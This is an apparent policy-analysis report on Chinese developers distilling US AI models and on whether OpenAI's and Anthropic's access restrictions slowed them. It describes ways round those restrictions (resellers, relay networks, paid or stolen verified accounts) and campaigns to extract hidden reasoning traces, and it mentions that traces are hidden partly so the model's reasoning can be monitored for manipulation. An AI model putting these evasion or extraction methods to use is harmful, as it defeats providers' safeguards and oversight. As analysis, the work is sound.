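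Team Cymru considers the volume consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but it could not read the queries. The ratio of text sent to text received does not show whether the relays were used for distillation. A developer collecting long worked solutions would expect to receive much more text than it sent, but these relays sent more than they received. Coding assistants would produce this pattern because they send large parts of a project with every request and get back a few changed lines. Another form of distillation, in which a developer uses Claude to grade its own model's answers, would also produce it, because the grader reads long answers and returns short verdicts.

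Payment data have the same weakness. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), a survey of 100 resellers by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after US model launches. Distillers could explain the rise, since they would want a new model's answers quickly, but the programmers WIRED met were also eager to try each new Anthropic model. Chainalysis says it cannot confirm the cause.

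Ordinary use can also supply data for distillation. A transfer station can store every query and answer that passes through it, and a programmer's session contains real problems and solutions the programmer has checked. Qian found Chinese developers who said that resellers make their real profit from these records, but she could not verify that resellers systematically sell them. Datasets of Claude outputs with no clear origin circulate online.

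### What a US company can see through a relay

CNAS sorts the evidence available to a US company into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who the customer is, where the traffic comes from and how the customer behaves over time. A transfer station replaces the customer's identity and location with its own. It also mixes many people's queries, which makes any one person's behaviour harder to distinguish.

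The prompts still have to reach the model, so a US company can notice one that asks for training data. But it may be unable to link that prompt to thousands of similar ones from other accounts. If the prompt goes through a cloud provider, the model's developer may not see it at all. Amazon, for instance, promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts with the companies whose models it hosts.

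Filtering by location also flags some customers by mistake. One developer received OpenAI's 2024 warning and did not know which of several projects had caused it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*, the trigger was apparently a small program that carried about 5% of the traffic and ran on the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Stricter filtering would catch more resellers but also more customers like this one.

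Outsiders can find the relays, as Team Cymru did before giving their addresses to the AI companies. But the first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them. CNAS also says operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a blacklist.

### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

A model trained on a reseller's outputs learns from whichever model actually produced them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from each, making 24 connections, and compared the results with those from the official APIs.

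The researchers identified the model behind a connection by sending it a set of questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. This test was right 96% of the time on connections whose model they already knew. Of the 24 resold connections, 11 failed the test and three more gave replies unusually far from the official model's.

Failure did not always mean a worse model. By the matches in the study's results, four of the 11 connections seemed to supply a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The rest seemed to supply something older, cheaper or weaker. Two connections sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from Zhipu. (That identification is hard to believe, because both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, far closer than a model that small should come. Some stronger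 model was probably answering.)

Passing the test did not guarantee quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. Across the 24 connections, they found no relation between price and the loss of accuracy.

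The harm to a student model depends on whether its developer can check the answers. With exam questions, the developer can discard wrong answers and ask again. A correct answer takes about 1.2 queries at 84% accuracy and about 2.7 at 37%, so the developer can still collect usable data by making more queries. With open-ended work such as designing software, there may be no simple check, and the bad answers go into the training set.

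Small buyers probably suffer most from this. A large developer can run the same kind of test before it buys in bulk, or get its own accounts and avoid resellers. The audit also tested only three services, more than a year after OpenAI's block, so it does not show how good resold data were in 2024.

### The extractions of late 2024

In the autumn of 2024, a few months after the block, Microsoft security researchers saw people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed they might be linked to DeepSeek, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). Microsoft alerted OpenAI, as PYMNTS noted in *Microsoft Investigates DeepSeek-Tied Group's Access to OpenAI Data*. DeepSeek released V3 that December, and it was the best Chinese model on the ECI at the turn of the year.

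In February 2026 OpenAI openly made a similar accusation, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation and had evaded its restrictions through third-party routers that hid the source, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). This makes the Microsoft account more believable, although OpenAI may have been describing a later period and has an interest in the outcome.

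If the Microsoft account is right, the block failed to stop a large extraction of data by people with suspected links to DeepSeek, the developer that was about to take the Chinese lead. How much the data contributed to V3 is unknown. Answers collected in the autumn could have arrived in time for the last stages of V3's training, but the sources did not tell Bloomberg which OpenAI model the group had queried or whether DeepSeek trained on the answers.

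ECI scores give little evidence about whether the block slowed Chinese AI progress. Chinese models gained almost as many points in the six months after the block as in the six months before, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 think-tank report, argues more broadly that benchmark data cannot separate China's own engineering progress from gains through distillation.

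The leak does not show that the block had no effect. Without the block, DeepSeek might have collected the same data, or it might have collected more data sooner, and V3 might have been stronger. Microsoft's researchers could see only people who got through, so they would not have detected a smaller developer that lost access in July and gave up.

The block is also weak evidence about the effect of stricter controls. Access from China was already unreliable before July 2024, and companies could still use Azure or a reseller afterwards, so the block might have made little difference even if distillation matters a great deal.

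CNAS describes an experiment that would directly measure the value of distilled data by training the same Chinese model twice, once with the data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and a realistic run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. To estimate the effect of the block, they would also need to know how much more data DeepSeek would have collected if OpenAI had left the API open.

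## Hidden and summarised reasoning since September 2024

Chinese developers can use resellers to get around a regional block, but not to obtain text that the US company never sends. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning traces of o1 since it announced the model on 12 September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did better than o1 on a well-known mathematics test. Hiding the traces therefore did not stop a Chinese developer from building a strong reasoning model. It may still have slowed Chinese developers or made their models worse, because in most experiments since then, student models have learned more from full traces than from shortened ones.

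### What OpenAI withheld and when others followed

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, OpenAI explained its decision to hide the model's reasoning trace, giving most space to monitoring. It wanted to be able to read the trace for signs of problems such as the model manipulating a user. That works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its content rules, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also listed user experience and competitive advantage as reasons. The post mentions neither China nor distillation, though a wish to stop rivals from training on the traces would fit under competitive advantage.

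Users saw a summary written by a model instead. OpenAI also trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer, which gave back a little of what it had hidden. API customers paid for the reasoning tokens without seeing them, a detail that the programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called frustrating. (OpenAI later offered summaries through the API, on condition that the customer passed an identity check.)

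Google's API still returned full reasoning traces around the turn of 2025, when Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 of them for *s1* (2025). Anthropic was hiding at least part of Claude's reasoning by February 2026, when it accused Moonshot in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. Moonshot would have had no need to do this if Anthropic had shown the traces in full. By August 2026 all three companies hid the raw text, but researchers had shown that it could leak from all three APIs, according to the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026).

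Only OpenAI's decision dates from September 2024. A Chinese developer who wanted raw reasoning traces from a US model could still get them from Google that winter. From January 2025, anyone could also generate traces with R1, whose weights DeepSeek had published. A change in the capability lag after September 2024 could therefore at most reflect the loss of OpenAI's traces while others were available.

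### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A developer who trains a student on a teacher's text adjusts the student so that it becomes more likely to produce that text itself, one token at a time. For a question $x$ and a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, the training increases

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the log probability the student assigns to the next token, given the question and the teacher's preceding tokens. A longer text has more terms, and in a worked solution most are easy to learn because each step follows from the one before.

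Suppose a student model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both, and is trained only on the answer, 401. It has only a token or so to learn from and has to get from the question to the number in one step, so it may just memorise 401.

From a summary, the student might learn that the teacher counted the multiples of 3 and of 5 and then excluded the multiples of 15. This gives the student the method, but not the arithmetic or any indication of where the method goes wrong.

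The raw trace might start by counting 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of 15. The teacher adds the first two numbers, subtracts 66 and gets 467. It then tries the same method on the numbers up to 15 and gets 7, but finds only 6 when it counts them one by one. It corrects the method by subtracting the multiples of 15 twice, which gives 401. A student trained on many such traces can learn both the individual steps and the habit of testing a method on a small case.

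Real traces are much longer. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-mini used about 9,900 tokens per problem on 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a single whole number.

### A thousand traces, and a study that had none

The *s1* experiment shows how few traces can be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write a trace and an answer for each. They removed faulty entries and any question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

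Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or a few tens of dollars at the cloud prices cited in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The Gemini teacher solved 18. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the model's score rose from 49.0% to 59.6%, still far below o1-preview's 73.3%.

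The researchers judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, and its large gain despite so many wrong answers suggests that it did. But they did not train a student on the same questions without the traces, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the traces. Careful selection also mattered. Training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 gave hardly better results than training on the chosen 1,000.

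Huang and colleagues, a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published their results in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Although OpenAI hid its models' reasoning traces, the team obtained tens of thousands of long solutions from its API and trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B on them. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview.

The paper's title refers to surpassing o1-preview, but a difference of one problem in 30 is well within chance. The student did not overtake its teacher, o1-mini, which solved 21, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out. The result shows that a team without access to the raw traces could get a student to about o1-preview's level in competition mathematics. However, Huang and colleagues give no AIME score for the Qwen model before training, so the contribution of OpenAI's output is unknown.

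In a second experiment, they tested whether the training helped outside mathematics. They selected about 5,000 of the o1 answers, translated them into Chinese and trained a general Qwen model on 10,750 examples in the two languages. Its scores on open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one test and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. It scored slightly lower than before on two tests of factual knowledge and six points lower on a third. The model had learned to give fuller, more reflective answers but had not gained factual knowledge, which is roughly what one would expect from training on 5,000 mathematics solutions.

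### How R1 learned to reason without o1's traces

R1 is the best natural experiment on hidden traces. It scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for the full o1. On GPQA Diamond it scored 71.5%, slightly below both o1 models.

DeepSeek says the reasoning came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way directly from V3-Base, the unrefined version of its general model, with no examples of reasoning to imitate.

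For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. A program then checked each one, by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics or by running the code against test cases in programming. A correct attempt earned a reward, and so did keeping to a format that separates the reasoning from the answer. The training compared each attempt with the other 15:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

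Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training encourages that attempt, or discourages it if $A_i$ is negative. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four are correct. Those four each get an $A_i$ of about +1.73, and the other twelve each get about −0.58. Training then makes every token of a correct attempt somewhat more likely, including the reasoning tokens, although the checker never evaluates the reasoning.

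DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It also suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. A student model would otherwise copy these habits from a teacher model's reasoning trace.

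If this account is accurate, nobody needed o1's traces to build a model that reasons well in mathematics and programming. Ready-made traces could still have replaced some of the trial and error, since the 10,400 rounds involved 5.3 million attempts, each of which could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The method also requires a program that can recognise a correct answer, which is easy to write for a mathematics contest but very hard to write for a legal brief or a business plan.

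R1-Zero also needed a capable starting model. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, which gives no information about which attempt was better. V3-Base could already solve some of the problems, and part of that ability may have come from US models. The web contains many answers copied from ChatGPT, so a developer can train on some of them unintentionally. DeepSeek may also have collected outputs deliberately, as the Microsoft researchers suspected when they saw the large extractions of autumn 2024.

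Unlike R1-Zero, the released R1 also had supervised training. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, and later added another round of examples that also covered writing and general questions. Outputs from a US model could have entered at either supervised stage, but that would not explain R1-Zero's results in mathematics, because R1-Zero went through neither stage.

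US officials and companies have made the accusation more or less directly. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. Even if he was right, DeepSeek may have used ordinary answers from models such as GPT-4o, which have no long reasoning trace for OpenAI to hide. In September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry rejected a later, broader set of US allegations as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

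Hiding o1-preview's traces cannot have delayed DeepSeek's first model of that level by more than about four months, the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Nobody could have trained on the traces before OpenAI released the model. The true delay was probably shorter, since collecting traces and training on them takes time, and DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it released only in December. The dates don't limit the possible effect on quality, and with o1's traces R1 might have been a better model on the same date.

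### Full traces against summaries

Later experiments compared students that had the same teacher but saw different amounts of its reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students learned to carry out tasks on websites. Those trained on the teacher's actions and full reasoning completed 41.5% of the test tasks, compared with 33.6% for those trained without the reasoning.

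Truncating the teacher's reasoning hurt students more than removing it, probably because they also learned to break off mid-thought. The teacher's reasoning notes averaged about 1,000 characters per step. Students completed 31.0% of tasks when the researchers cut each note at 500 characters, and 26.8% when they cut it at 250. A reasoning summary should do less harm because it doesn't break off. However, when the researchers let the teacher think for longer, the student's score dropped to 24.4%, and they suspect that the teacher had begun to write a condensed version of its reasoning.

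Condensed reasoning did much better in *Compress-Distill*, a larger experiment by Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026). They took about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers and had other models shorten them to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length. The full traces produced the most accurate students at every size and with both teachers, but students trained on the shortened traces reached up to 96% of that accuracy. That figure is a best case, because the shortening models had the full traces and were producing training material, whereas a US company has no reason to make its summaries good for training.

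OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports the comparison closest to the actual restriction. The teacher was an Astra-class model working on programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student, one on the summaries that users see and one on the full traces, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. The scores below, in per cent, come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro both test cyber skills. The reasoning budget is the amount of text the student may write per task, in weighted tokens.

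| Reinforcement learning | Reasoning budget | Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | about 520,000 | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| Before | about 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After | about 520,000 | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| After | about 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After | about 16,000 | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

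With a large token budget, the student trained on full traces scored eight to ten points higher. Kimi K3 beat the previous month's best open-weight model by a similar margin, eight points, on ExploitBench, though the test conditions may have differed. With a small budget, the student trained on summaries scored higher, probably because it had learned to reason briefly while the other ran out of tokens. Griot and colleagues similarly found that students trained on shortened traces achieved much more accuracy per token. A developer who cannot afford to offer its users long reasoning might therefore lose little by having only summaries to train on.

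OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that hidden traces are worth protecting, and it tested only one student model with one training recipe. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. After further reinforcement learning, their student models trained on easily available API data improved as much as those trained on the full hidden traces.

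The amount of reinforcement learning may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI used only a little, which reduced the advantage of full traces from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro but increased it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. With much more, a student model may learn on its own most of what the summary left out, much as R1-Zero did. In that case, a Chinese developer without the full traces would need more chip time, and how far it fell behind would depend on how much chip time it could spare.

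Much distillation does not involve reasoning traces. The Reuters review of Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), includes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. According to Just Security, Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers during reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's method relies on an automatic checker, which does not work for open-ended tasks. Scores from a model like Claude can replace the checker on those tasks, and the developer does not need to see the reasoning behind them.

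### Attempts to extract the hidden text

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an organised attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether the rest was connected.

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully shut the operation down. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons. Anthropic's February 2026 accusation makes the link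 somewhat more plausible, but Anthropic also competes with Moonshot.

The 16,000 prompts were attempts, and OpenAI's count does not show how many succeeded. If one in sixteen did, the operators would have obtained 1,000 traces, as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used. The peak activity came too late to help Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, so any benefit would show up in a later model.

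Whoever was responsible went to considerable trouble to get the raw reasoning text, even though ordinary queries returned answers and summaries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also counts distilling reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of distillation. People who train models evidently expect full traces to be worth the effort. They could be mistaken, but their expectation is hard to reconcile with the view that summaries work just as well.

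The episode also raises doubts about how well hidden the traces were before the autumn of 2026. In OpenAI's own tests, simulated attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against the original defences of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic similarly claimed a reduction of around 90 to 99 percent in harvested data. If results outside the companies are similar, the traces became far harder to obtain in the autumn of 2026 than in the previous two years. The ECI scores of 1 September 2026 are too early to show any effect of that change.

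## OpenAI's identity checks of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking API customers for identity documents before they could use some of its newest models and features. The first major model to require the check was o3. According to the latest scores, Chinese developers took 6.7 months to match o3 on the ECI, longer than they took to match any of the four previous leading US models. This is the best before-and-after evidence that the check slowed them, but it rests on small differences in score. OpenAI also let most of its biggest customers use o3 without showing ID.

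### What OpenAI asked for and what it withheld

To pass organization verification, someone at the customer had to present a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and China is not one of those countries. Each ID could verify one organization every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organizations would not qualify, Business Standard reported. An outside company, Persona, checked the documents and compared them with a selfie. OpenAI's existing models stayed available without the check, according to heise online's *AI access only with verification*.

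The rules for o3 depended on the customer's usage tier, a level from 1 to 5 that rose with use of the API. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, unverified customers in tiers 1 to 3 could use neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini when the models came out on 16 April. Unverified customers in tiers 4 and 5 could use both, but got no reasoning summaries and could not stream o3's answers (receive them piece by piece as the model writes). OpenAI soon required the identity check for its image generator, gpt-image-1, too. A help text from mid-2025, which a developer quoted in *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, also gives tiers 4 and 5 access to o3 "with some exceptions".

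Anyone distilling o3 on a large scale would probably have used the API enough to reach tier 4. They would then have had o3's answers without verification and missed only the reasoning summaries, which OpenAI's own experiment suggests are less useful than full traces. The check did not take summaries away from anyone, because the API first offered them on the day of o3's release, as Willison noted. Unverified customers could still do in late April what they had done in March, so the check could slow a Chinese developer only by withholding something new.

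After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, unverified developers complained that they could not use it either. By the autumn of 2026 the rules had changed again, and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* provided for identity checks, business checks or both, depending on the product. OpenAI may compare a company's documents with official registration or tax records. One person can verify only one account or organization. This limit does not reset after 90 days, and further attempts can lead to a block. Customers who fail verification keep the access they already have. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI cut its five usage tiers to three, so the 2025 exemption for tiers 4 and 5 no longer exists in that form.

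### Was DeepSeek the target?

OpenAI wrote on the support page introducing the check that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, and that it wanted "to mitigate unsafe use of AI". The explanation mentioned neither China nor distillation. OpenAI did not reply when a reporter asked which threats had prompted the check, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*.

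Journalists and analysts linked the check to DeepSeek. Dataconomy wrote that it might also be meant to prevent theft of intellectual property, and pointed to the large extraction of data that Microsoft's researchers had seen in late 2024. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the research company Forrester, listed three likely reasons for the check: preventing such theft, keeping out developers from hostile countries, and finding the person behind a dangerous prompt.

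The features that required verification are better evidence of OpenAI's motives than its wording. A distiller would want summaries of the model's reasoning as well as its answers, while a fraudster would have little use for the summaries. OpenAI withheld them even from its biggest unverified customers, which makes most sense as a defence against distillation. It also required verification for its image generator, which suggests a different worry, such as faked pictures, so OpenAI probably had more than one aim.

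### What the check makes harder, and the ways round it

The check makes each new account harder to get, which matters most if OpenAI is quick to close the old ones. If OpenAI never notices a distiller, one ID is enough, but if it bans each account after a week, the distiller needs 52 accounts to work for a year. Under the 2025 rule, 13 people could have supplied them by taking turns, since each could verify a new organization after 90 days. Under the 2026 rule, it takes 52 people. It would also have taken 52 in 2025 if OpenAI had refused IDs it had already seen on a banned account. Being able to refuse those IDs is the main benefit of knowing who customers are.

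A distiller can also pay someone in a supported country to pass the check, or use a stolen account. The Gartner analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew that criminals could simply hijack a verified customer's login, and that OpenAI was verifying organizations and not their individual users. A reseller needs to pass only once per account and can then serve many customers from it. (The check did cause trouble for at least some intermediaries. One developer on the forum reported that requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many companies' models, failed too.)

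OpenAI also offered the models through ChatGPT. Subscribers to the paid Plus, Pro and Team plans could use o3 from its first day, and free users could try o4-mini, according to the launch text reprinted by iClarified. Collecting thousands of answers through a chat window is slower than through an API, but a group with many accounts could automate the process.

OpenAI's check did not cover other US companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4 points below o3 on the ECI, was already out. On 9 July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scores within 0.2 points of o3. So even a developer with no access to o3 had to wait only 12 weeks after its release for a teacher model of the same general ability, provided it could get around xAI's own access limits.

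### Developers' objections

Many of the complaints came from developers with no apparent connection to China. The opening post of *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification* argued that the check invaded privacy without stopping distillation. It pointed out that Persona's policy let the company keep face scans for up to three years, and that Persona's customers, including OpenAI, could retrieve ID documents. Others in the thread doubted that the check was legal under EU data protection law, because people cannot freely consent to a face scan if they have no other way to get the product.

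In the earlier thread, several developers were willing to verify their identity but could not. One had submitted a blurry photo of a driving licence, and every later attempt led to the same expired link. Another, who was building a company alone, had started looking for alternatives to OpenAI because an arbitrary ban could cut off his customers.

Nobody identifying themselves as OpenAI staff replied in either thread, and one developer said the company's support chat had not replied for days. According to OpenAI's current help page, staff cannot override a result, though some customers can retry or appeal.

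One developer who refused to verify his identity listed paying someone else for access to GPT-5 as one of his options. If many developers paid others for access, the check would have sent honest customers to resellers, where their queries would make it harder to spot queries used for distillation.

The opening post also claimed that the check had clearly not slowed DeepSeek. This claim had little basis in mid-2025. DeepSeek had released R1 three months before the check, and its May 2025 update was still five points below o3.

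### How long Chinese developers took to match o3

The case for an effect starts with scores that Epoch AI published in early 2026. No Chinese model had matched o3 by then, more than eight months after its release. The best Chinese score seemed not to have risen since July 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly lower in November.

Most of that apparent standstill disappeared when Epoch AI refitted the index. The table also includes scores from Epoch AI's May comparison of open and closed models, its mid-2026 ranking of the longest leads, and its September data.

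| Scores from | o3 (16 Apr 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (25 Jul) | Kimi K2 Thinking (6 Nov) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 Dec) | First to match o3 | Months after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 146.76 | 145.26 | 145.05 | 144.60 | none yet | – |
| May 2026 | 147.27 | 145.81 | 145.60 | 146.46 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.5 |
| Mid-2026 | 147.10 | 144.95 | 146.08 | 146.64 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.5 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | 147.06 | 144.77 | 146.11 | 146.47 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.7 |

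On the latest scores, Kimi K2 Thinking was the first Chinese model to match o3, on 6 November 2025, though only just. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the first to score higher, on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release. That date is the same in all three later sets of scores.

Small errors could change the estimated lag a great deal. In the early-2026 scores, Qwen3 was 1.5 points short of o3. Another half a point, about two weeks' progress for Chinese developers, would have made it level. They would have matched o3 in 3.3 months, faster than they had matched o1.

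The 90% ranges also overlap heavily, at 144.5 to 148.8 for o3 and 141.9 to 148.4 for Qwen3. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 40% chance that Qwen3 was no more than a point behind o3, or was ahead of it. The September scores put Qwen3 2.3 points behind and have narrower ranges, which cuts the chance to just under one in four. So Qwen3 was probably more than a point behind o3 in July.

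The next table shows how long Chinese developers took to match other US leaders, as a check on whether 6.7 months is unusually long. It uses the September scores and the one-point rule throughout.

| US leader | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 3.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 5.3 |
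| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 3.8 |
| **o3** | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.7 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |

Chinese developers took longer to match o3 and later models, as one would expect if the check had worked. But Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in February 2024, before any of the restrictions, also took 6.7 months to match. And the waits for GPT-5 and later models overlap with Anthropic's ownership rule, so the increase cannot all be attributed to OpenAI's check.

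Gemini 2.5 Pro provides the strongest evidence against the idea that the identity check slowed Chinese developers. If being unable to train on o3's outputs had weakened Chinese models, they should have taken longer to match every US model, including Google's. Yet Alibaba matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.8 months, and all but 16 days of that time came after o3's release. Moonshot matched o3 another 3.4 months later. o3 is 2.4 points stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at the Chinese pace of 12.6 points a year, that gap would take about 2.3 months to close. The check might explain the remaining month or so, but a single release date can easily shift by that much for other reasons.

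A shortage of chips is one of those reasons. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ calculations for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-235B Thinking in July, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking in November. The computing power used to train leading Chinese models therefore barely grew over that period. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which is much less certain, is about 14 times its figure for Qwen3. Still, Moonshot passed o3's level with Kimi K2.5, using an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the shortage did not put that level out of reach.

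The timing of releases may matter as much. Chinese developers kept releasing models after July. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai each released one in the last week of September, but the best of them raised the top Chinese score by only 0.2 points. Three stronger models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, then came out within a 12-week period. The best US score also rose by just 0.3 points between GPT-5 in early August and Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November, even though identity checks did not limit OpenAI's or Google's access to their own models.

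## Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic's September 2025 rule bars customers based on who owns them, whereas OpenAI's identity check applied to the person behind an account. Anthropic's rule is the only one of the four restrictions after which the capability lag was longer by both measures. The rule could have caused that only if Chinese developers lost access to Claude, and Anthropic's own reports suggest that most of them did not. A year after adopting the rule, the company attributed about 190 million exchanges (each a query and its answer) to five Chinese developers.

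### What the rule bars

Anthropic already refused customers in China, but a Chinese company could still buy Claude through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) was meant to close this loophole. The rule bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

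If a Beijing company owns 80% of a Singapore holding company that wholly owns a German software firm, the German firm loses access to Claude, even if it has no office or customer in China. If the Beijing company owned 40%, the German firm would fall below the ownership threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Beijing company controlled it in some other way.

The rule took effect immediately and could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. The Decoder reported that it also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. As written, the rule is stricter than OpenAI's 2024 block, under which Chinese companies could still use OpenAI's models on Azure.

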